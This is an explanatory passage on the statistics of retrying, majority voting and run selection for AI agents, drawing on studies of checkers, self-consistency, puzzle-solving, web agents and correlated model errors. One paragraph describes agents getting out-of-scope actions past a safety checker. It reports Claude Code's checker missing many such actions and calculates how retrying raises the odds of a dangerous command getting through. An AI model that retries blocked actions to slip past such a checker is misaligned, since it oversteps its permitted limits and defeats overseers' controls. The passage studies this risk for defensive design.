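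The formula does not depend on the number of attempts. The probabilities are the same after a rejection as before it, so every attempt produces right and wrong accepted answers in a ratio of 57 to 8.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 8% | 35% | 88% |
| 2 | 77% | 11% | 12% | 88% |
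| 3 | 84% | 12% | 4% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 88% |

Retrying makes the agent less likely to end up with no answer, but it also raises the chance of delivering a wrong one from 8% to 12%. To make accepted answers more reliable, the developer has to improve the agent or the checker. Halving the checker's miss rate to 10% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 88% to 93%, whereas eliminating false blocks would barely change it.

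Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first raised this concern for language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry short programming problems until their code passed a basic set of tests, then used a larger set to check whether the code was correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they had. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to use a weak model at all.

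There is a best number of attempts because problems differ in difficulty. The formula alone doesn't account for this, since it gives every attempt the same chance of being right if accepted. Suppose the agent gets half of all problems right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, with the same checker as before. Accepted answers from the first attempt are still right 88% of the time. But most problems that need a second attempt are hard, and accepted answers from that attempt are right only 77% of the time. By the fifth attempt this falls to 67%. With unlimited attempts, 82% of all accepted answers are right, so retrying makes accepted answers less reliable on average.

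Lu and colleagues later tested 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts and found that the formula's limit predicted the actual improvement well, especially with more attempts. Iyengar showed that a checker can do harm if the agent gets only one attempt. On a set of real software problems, filtering the agent's fixes with a model reduced the share the agent solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

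Iyengar also found that the miss rate depends on the agent. The basic programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler and so harder to catch. A developer who switches to a stronger agent should therefore measure the checker's miss rate again. These results are consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produced more false successes, because they measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests miss 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. The share falls to about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time, even if the tests miss 31% of its errors.

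Retrying is also a risk when a checker controls dangerous actions, because an action it blocks once may get through the next time. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three separate rounds and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. If a checker misses 11% of dangerous commands and judges each attempt independently, an agent has a 30% chance of getting one through in three tries and a 90% chance in twenty. The real figures are probably lower, because a checker that recognises a danger once will often recognise it again. The risk is still a good reason to stop an agent after a few blocks in a row, as Claude Code does.

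An agent can do better than the formula predicts if it learns from each rejection. In one experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents had up to eight chances to repair a failed request. When the only feedback was that the work had failed, two models repaired 30% of their mistakes in the first round and 54% to 59% after all eight, with little improvement after the fourth. One round of feedback that named the failed tests worked about as well as three rounds without that detail.

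## When does running a step several times and voting help?

Majority voting works only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. It needs no checker, whereas retrying until a checker accepts an answer is only as reliable as the checker.

### Condorcet's condition

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of them right. If each voter has the same chance of picking the right one, that chance is greater than one half, and the voters make their errors independently, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out these conditions formally.

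With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The same kind of sum gives the results for larger groups.

| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.1% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |

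If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It also matters whether the voters' errors are independent. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if one witness misleads them all, and so can copies of a model that read the same misleading prompt.

Agents usually have more than two options, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that voters only have to be more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one. Suppose each voter chooses the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time. A vote among 11 picks the right answer only 41% of the time, but a vote among 1,001 picks it 96.5% of the time.

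The number of votes needed depends mainly on the gap between the right answer and its closest rival. In another of List and Goodin's examples, each voter is right 35% of the time and chooses any given wrong answer at most 20% of the time. A group of 101 such voters is right 97% of the time. The group of 101 voters in the previous example is right only 69% of the time, although each of its voters is more reliable.

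### Voting on a model's final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made majority voting a standard technique for language models. At the time, researchers usually had a model reason through a problem once, choosing the most likely next word at each point. The Google team instead sampled 40 lines of reasoning per problem, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took the most common final answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

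A vote that gave more weight to answers with a higher probability under the model scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong lines of reasoning similar probabilities. Agreement between samples was therefore a better sign of a right answer than the model's own probabilities.

Voting can only choose among answers that the model produces. When UL2, a smaller model, was asked to join the last letters of four words, it scored 0% both with and without voting.

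Self-consistency takes a single vote on the final answers, which is too late for a long chain of steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot repair mistakes, forty runs of 1,000 steps would almost certainly all produce wrong answers.

### Sampling until one answer leads

Meyerson and colleagues avoid this problem by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, samples answers to a step until one has k more votes than any other. This takes k samples if they all agree and more if they don't.

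To see how reliable this is, suppose that each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer otherwise. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after the wrong one has received w votes. The right answer must have w + k votes, so the sequence has probability

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now replace every right vote with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a right one. The wrong answer wins this reversed sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the reversed one, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a reversed counterpart, so the total chances of a right and a wrong decision are in the same ratio. Since they add up to 1, the right answer wins with probability

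p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k].

At p = 90% and k = 3, this is 99.86%. The worst case is when all the wrong votes go to the same answer, because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to outvote.

The number of votes follows from how fast the lead grows. Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, an average change of 2p − 1. Building a lead of k therefore takes about

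k / (2p − 1)

votes, provided that the right answer nearly always wins. At p = 90% and k = 3, this is fewer than four votes. A simple majority would need nine votes to be more reliable, because it spends as many on easy steps as on disputed ones.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

For a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error, voting must pick a wrong answer no more than about once in 9.5 million steps. How many votes ahead the winning answer must be to achieve this depends on how often a single sample is right.

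| Chance that one sample is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 91% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The chances in the last column exceed 90% because k has to be a whole number. At p = 99%, for example, a lead of 3 would give only a 36% chance of completing the task. The row for 60% shows that voting takes many more runs when a model is right only slightly more often than it is wrong.

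Raising the required lead, k, by one vote makes a wrong decision about p/(1 − p) times less likely, or 99 times at p = 99%. A small increase in k therefore allows many more steps. At p = 99%, a 90% chance of getting every step right requires k = 2 for 1,000 steps, k = 4 for a million and k = 5 for a billion. Because k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, the total number of votes grows roughly as s ln s. The votes on each step can run in parallel, so the delay grows only in proportion to s.

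The computation needed grows much faster if the harness votes on blocks of m steps, where two answers match only if they agree on every step. A sampled block is entirely right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the most common wrong block contains one particular mistake and has probability p^(m−1) × (1 − p). The right block is still p/(1 − p) times as common as that one, so the required lead hardly changes.

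However, only a share p^(m−1) of the samples contain either the right block or its rival. The rest contain other mistakes and add to neither count, so the harness needs 1/p^(m−1) times as many samples to build the same lead. At p = 99%, this factor is 1.1 for blocks of 10 steps, 2.7 for blocks of 100, and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000. Each sample is m times as long, but there are m times fewer blocks, so these effects cancel out. Having fewer blocks to vote on also lowers k a little, but this saving is tiny compared with the exponential growth in samples.

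### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that determined every move, the previous move and the current position. The model returned its move and the new position, which the harness put into the next prompt. No prompt included the earlier history, so a long record of past moves could not cause errors.

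The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Before the full run, they ran it twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps to see whether its errors recurred. No step was wrong both times, as expected if errors were independent. But a sample of this size could easily miss rare steps that the model tends to get wrong repeatedly. There could still be up to about three such steps in every 10,000, or some 300 in the whole puzzle.

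MAKER also discards suspicious answers, which are those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers longer than about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was wrong. In one wrong answer, the model tried to take disk 2 from under disk 1, and so found three possible moves where the strategy allowed only one. It then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Suspicious answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

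With k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Without voting, a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would have had practically no chance of doing so. A million correct decisions in a row suggest that voting reduced the error rate to no more than about three in a million, though a single successful run can't confirm the 95% chance of success that the researchers had aimed for.

Most votes ended after three rounds, but step 10,241 took 18. The researchers published two of the wrong answers to this step. In both, the model read the list of disks on a peg in the wrong order and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Both answers moved disk 13 onto that peg but recorded the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to win. A simple program that checked moves against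 the puzzle's rules would have rejected both answers without a vote, because both put a larger disk on a smaller one.

### What made the puzzle suitable

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, so the model only had to carry them out. Each step had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. A request to "clean up old branches" has none of these advantages.

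In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let gpt-4.1-mini decide how to break multiplications of five-digit and six-digit numbers into steps. The system held votes on how to split each problem, solve the parts and combine the results. With a high enough k, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. Nobody had to define the steps in advance, but each multiplication still had one right answer that was easy to compare.

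Voting also helps only if no step is too hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting, with k = 3, on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt supplied a strategy, and the model made one move per call.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Solved without voting | Solved with voting |
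|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle in nearly every run but never solved the 255-move one, so length alone does not explain the failures. The shorter puzzle contained steps that the model got wrong more than half the time. o4-mini also got some steps wrong more than half the time in the puzzles with 12 or more checkers per side, often because it left out a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

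Voting makes a hard step less reliable when a wrong answer is the most likely one. If the right answer has a 45% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 55%, the formula gives the right answer a 35% chance of winning when the vote requires a lead of 3, and a 17% chance when it requires a lead of 8. A developer who plans to vote on every step therefore needs to know the error rate on the hardest steps, not just the average.

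### Voting before an action

When steps have real effects, as in the branch cleanup, the copies have to either vote on proposed actions before the harness carries one out or work in separate copies of the environment.

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested voting before each action with an agent that used websites. At every step, the model proposed several actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and the harness carried out the most common one. They ran the agent on two sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which a program scored. Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on real websites, averaging about 17 steps, and another model judged whether the agent had succeeded.

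| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite tasks completed | Online-Mind2Web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on WebArena-Lite, with no further gain after ten proposals. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of proposals made the agent worse. The researchers ran that test only once for each setting, but the total drop in performance is larger than chance would usually produce.

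They suspect that votes were split among equivalent actions. A small model merged equivalent proposals before the count, but it may have missed many of them. Suppose an agent should search a shop for a product and can do so in three ways, each of which the model proposes 15% of the time. A single proposal is then right 45% of the time. The model also proposes one particular wrong action 25% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% over many other actions. If the harness counts the three ways of searching separately, a large vote will almost always choose the wrong action, so adding votes can make the agent much less accurate than using a single proposal.

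Lee and colleagues also replaced the vote count with an arbiter, a model that reads the page and the list of proposals and chooses one. With five proposals per step, this raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 20.2% to 27.4%, although the WebArena-Lite score barely changed. The arbiter helped when the proposals were divided, but it sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all of them shared. The researchers' final version therefore calls the arbiter only when the vote is close. It did better than majority voting on both tests and used less computing than taking many votes at every step.

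### Choosing among complete runs

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out another drawback of voting before each action, which is that it commits the agent to one plan even if a different approach would have been easier. Instead, several copies of the agent can complete the whole task independently, and the harness then keeps only one result.

Each copy then needs its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts in the same state as the others. These machines keep each copy's files and settings separate, but the copies can still interfere with each other through a shared email account, cloud folder or shopping cart. This approach suits work whose effects stay inside the machine until someone accepts the result, such as editing a document or writing code.

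The harness also needs a way to choose between complete runs, because they rarely match exactly. Two working programs may share hardly any lines, so ten attempts could get one vote each. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026), which studies coding agents, includes a rule that is close to a vote. It selects the attempt whose added and deleted lines overlap most, on average, with those of the other attempts. Any choice based on agreement can still fail if several attempts make the same plausible but wrong fix. *EGSS* (2026) describes this weakness in majority voting.

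Voting on whole answers also ignores their structure. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) notes that voting works very well when independent agents answer one shared question, because the error rate falls exponentially with the number of agents. But a program or a proof has many connected parts, and local checks, such as tests of single functions, can help identify which part is wrong.

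Another option is a *selector*, a model that compares the runs and picks one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Behavior Judge, a selector for agents that operate a desktop computer. For each action, a model compares the screen before and after and describes what changed. A second model then compares these descriptions across all the runs and chooses the best run.

In a single run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 62.6% of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a set of everyday jobs in office programs, browsers and other software. When Behavior Judge chose among ten runs, the figure rose to 69.9%. It reached 72.6% when five of the ten runs used GPT-5 and five used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

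In 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 runs succeeded and others failed, so the choice of run mattered. Behavior Judge picked a successful run in 78.4% of these 159 tasks. The published figures imply that random choice would have done so in about 62%, so Behavior Judge achieved somewhat less than half of the possible improvement over random choice. The figures also imply that at least one run succeeded in about 79% of all 361 tasks, which is the highest success rate any selector could have reached.

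The selector may be better than these figures suggest, because the test's scoring programs accept only one way of completing each task. When the researchers inspected the 35 apparent mistakes by hand, they judged that most of the chosen runs had succeeded, which raised the selector's accuracy to 92.8%. But they inspected only the apparent mistakes, so the inspection could only raise the score.

In most of the remaining failures, the written description was wrong, for example because the model had missed a minus sign. In others, the agent had spoiled its own correct work with unnecessary clicks, and Behavior Judge chose that run because its description was more detailed.

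Comparing the runs with each other worked much better than scoring them separately. With ten runs by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, Behavior Judge raised the success rate from 49.8% to 60.2% by comparing them. A selector that scored each run from 1 to 5 and chose the highest reached 50.4%.

Using more kinds of models did not always help. In a test with four runs per task, at least one run succeeded in 80.5% of tasks when each run used a different model, and in 79.1% when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did two runs each. But Behavior Judge, which selects one of the runs, picked a successful one less often with four models (68.4% of tasks) than with two (71.6%).

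## What if all the copies make the same mistake?

Voting removes errors that differ from copy to copy, but not a misreading of "old branches" that most of the copies share. Most real errors lie between these extremes, so voting helps more when the copies' errors overlap less.

### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation r between two voters' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one voter erred doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if both always err on the same cases.

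Suppose each of n voters is right with probability p, and count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single vote has variance p(1 − p). With independent voters, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)/n, so it settles closer to p as n grows. Correlation adds a term for every pair of voters, and the variance becomes

p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

A group of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent voters would have the same variance, and the size of that group is the *effective number of votes*. Nine voters with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.26, and adding more voters cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 3.33.

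*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two further sets of items, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

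In a simulation, nine independent voters with the same individual error rates as the real models were right about 94% of the time. Such voters would almost never all be wrong on the same item, but the real models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Giving the better models more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of these shared errors may be defensible interpretations. The models' errors could overlap less on tasks with clearer answers, although a test in which the models chose the better of two responses also gave about two effective votes.

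### The floor under the error rate

The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, but this variation doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The next table compares two invented agents answering yes-or-no questions. The *uneven agent* is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The *steady agent* is always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. Both are right 80% of the time overall, and repeated votes by either agent have a correlation of 0.25.

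| Votes | Uneven agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 84% |
| 11 | 85% | 88% |
| 101 | 80% | 99% |
| No limit | 80% | 100% |

Condorcet's condition implies that, with enough votes, the majority is almost certainly right on questions where a single vote is usually right, and almost certainly wrong on the others. As votes are added, the error rate therefore approaches the share of questions on which a single vote is usually wrong. Aksu (2026) proves this in *Odds Law* for voters whose errors are independent once everything they have in common is fixed. With more than two options, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

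The uneven agent does best with five votes, which are enough to correct most of its random errors. More votes mainly make it more consistently wrong on the hard fifth of the questions.

### Programs written independently

Engineers tried majority voting in software long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

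Twenty-seven students at two universities were told not to discuss their work with each other, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

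Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

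Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average group of three programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. The failures were correlated, and if they had been independent, the group would have failed on only about one input in a million. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time.

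Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents, using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected. Changing the tool or the language did not remove the overlap. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

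Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Nearly a third of the groups failed at least once. Judging by these figures, such a group typically failed on more than 400 inputs, about as many as one of its faulty members. A larger group would usually have outvoted the circle mistake, because most of the 48 programs did not contain it.

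### What happens when language models vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority answer scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since each question had only three wrong options.

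In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average. They conclude that voting does not help, but that is true only in comparison with the best models. A developer who can test models on similar questions is better off using the best one, but without such a test, voting offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

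Training models to reason at length might be expected to change how well voting works. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four reasoning models with four others, taking eight samples per problem. These are the results on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 95–96% | 84–90% |
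| Gain from voting | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 25.0% | 24.9% |

The other models had about three times as many errors to fix as the reasoning models, which accounts for nearly all of the reason voting seems to help them three times as much. On four other sets of problems, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. Althoubi could isolate this effect because two of the models, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can run with reasoning switched on or off. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On problems where fewer than half the samples were right, a vote was less likely to reach the right answer with reasoning on, although that difference could be due to chance. But reasoning also reduced the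 share of such problems from 37% to 14%.

Weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test significantly beat a plain count, and the weighted vote chose a different answer from the plain count only 1.5% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting can make a model worse on most questions even while its average score rises. Two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples per question. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 34% to 37%. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, voting lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions, while average accuracy rose from 27% to 31%.

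Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the losses are mostly small and a few gains are large. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time on each of three questions and usually gives the same wrong answer. On a fourth question it is right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. A vote among many copies loses 15 points on each of the first three questions and gains 60 on the fourth, which raises the average from 21% to 25%.

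Bahuguna's result applies to weak models on questions very hard for them. Neither model was trained to reason at length, and a single Llama answer was barely more accurate than a guess among four options. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will have far fewer steps where voting makes things worse, but voting cannot fix those steps.

### How often every model is wrong

No form of voting or selection can succeed on a case where every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted such cases across a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, using smaller groups for some tests.

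| Questions | Every model wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Hard programming problems | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | up to 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science tests drew on the same set of questions, but the free-response version left out the options. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will nearly always pick the right answer, if only by luck. For the same reason, the Colombian test, where at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, probably overstates what the models collectively knew.

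The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, and at least one model solved 94.8%. A majority vote usually scores well below the higher figure. Some of the 17 questions that every model got wrong may have mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as a shared error by the models. The Colombian test contained one such question, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

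The correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them err independently. All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, but on none if it is always even. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. In Chen's mathematics data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would be wrong on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed rate. The practical solution is to count joint failures on questions with known answers.

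### Using different models

An obvious remedy is to have different models vote instead of copies of the same model. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, programs and answers to trick questions.

They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score that is partly shared by all voters and partly the voter's own. For repeated samples from one model, these scores were almost perfectly correlated, with a median of 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples gained practically nothing. For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. Correlations between hidden scores are usually higher than the r in the formula for effective votes, so they can't be used in its place. Repeated samples aren't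 always so alike. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, no step in the test for repeated errors went wrong twice.

If the scores follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, and each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the floor is 14% at ρ = 0.6 and 6% at ρ = 0.3. At the correlation measured between families, even an unlimited vote would remove only about three in ten of a single voter's errors.

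Voting among different models helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On the harder of two tests, the majority scored ten points lower on average than the group's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When the models had similar accuracy, three different ones beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. The gain on a set of mathematics problems was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

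An increase in the error rate can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates a and b, and r is the correlation between these errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If two reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one reviewer with a less similar model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the new model wrongly accepts 25% of false claims, the result is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found something similar when it used the internal activity of pairs of models to judge claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted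 a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, that rate rose slightly.

### Using different evidence

Two different models will still make the same mistake if both lack the information they need, and more votes cannot supply it. Several of the hardest Colombian questions were about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling issued after their training.

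Aksu proves that no number of checks using the same evidence can together be more reliable than the best possible decision based on that evidence. Five models that read only "clean up old branches" can't establish whether the user meant the remote ones. A log showing who last used each branch would add new evidence, and so would an answer from the user.

The theorem doesn't show how much a particular piece of evidence will help, and none of these voting studies compared voters who had the same evidence with voters who had different evidence. The closest measurement is of single checkers, which missed far fewer out-of-scope actions once the request stated the missing rule. When missing information causes a mistake, supplying it is more likely to work than adding models, because it removes the cause of the shared error.

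### Setting the threshold by cost

When voters approve or reject an action, a simple majority treats wrong approval and wrong rejection as equally serious. A developer can instead require more or fewer approvals, depending on how serious each error would be.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 20 of them wrong, and five independent reviewers vote on every deletion. Each reviewer approves 90% of the acceptable deletions and 20% of the wrong ones. Rejecting an acceptable deletion wastes five minutes. The table shows the total time lost.

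| Approvals required | Wrong deletion costs 2 hours | Wrong deletion costs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10.5 hours | 105 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 3.0 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 6.9 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 33.5 hours | 33.6 hours |

A simple majority is best when a wrong deletion wastes two hours, and four approvals are best when it wastes 20. Requiring all five approvals is worse in both cases because it blocks 41% of the acceptable deletions. Correlation between the reviewers' votes weakens the effect of any threshold, and if they always voted alike, every threshold would give the same result.

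Li and Hai tested this remedy by choosing thresholds on half of their items and measuring the losses on the other half. Their loss score combines both kinds of error, weighted by how serious each is. It was 60.25 for a simple majority and 52.50 when they set the threshold using those weights but assumed independent errors. Including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77, so the weighting accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations, at least on short judgements like these. Changing the threshold cannot block a bad action that every reviewer approves.

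### When agreement is still evidence

How much agreement is worth depends on how often the voters are right and how easily their wrong answers coincide. Suppose two voters err independently and are each right with probability p. If both are wrong, their answers match with probability c. When the two agree, they are right with probability

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²c].

| One voter is right | Wrong answers match 20% of the time | Wrong answers always match |
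|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 92% | 69% |
| 30% | 48% | 16% |

The last column describes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an action. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer when the answer is a number or a file name, because there are many possible wrong answers and copies are less likely to pick the same one by chance. Shared errors lower all of these figures.

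The experiments broadly fit this pattern. When Althoubi tested the smaller Qwen3 model on the 500 mathematics problems, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement among the samples than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without. In Kohli's test, the nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. Nine independent voters would have been right on 99.99% of the items on which they all agreed.

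Agreement between samples was a poor sign of correctness for Bahuguna's small models. When the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than when its samples agreed least. In the paired-model study, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

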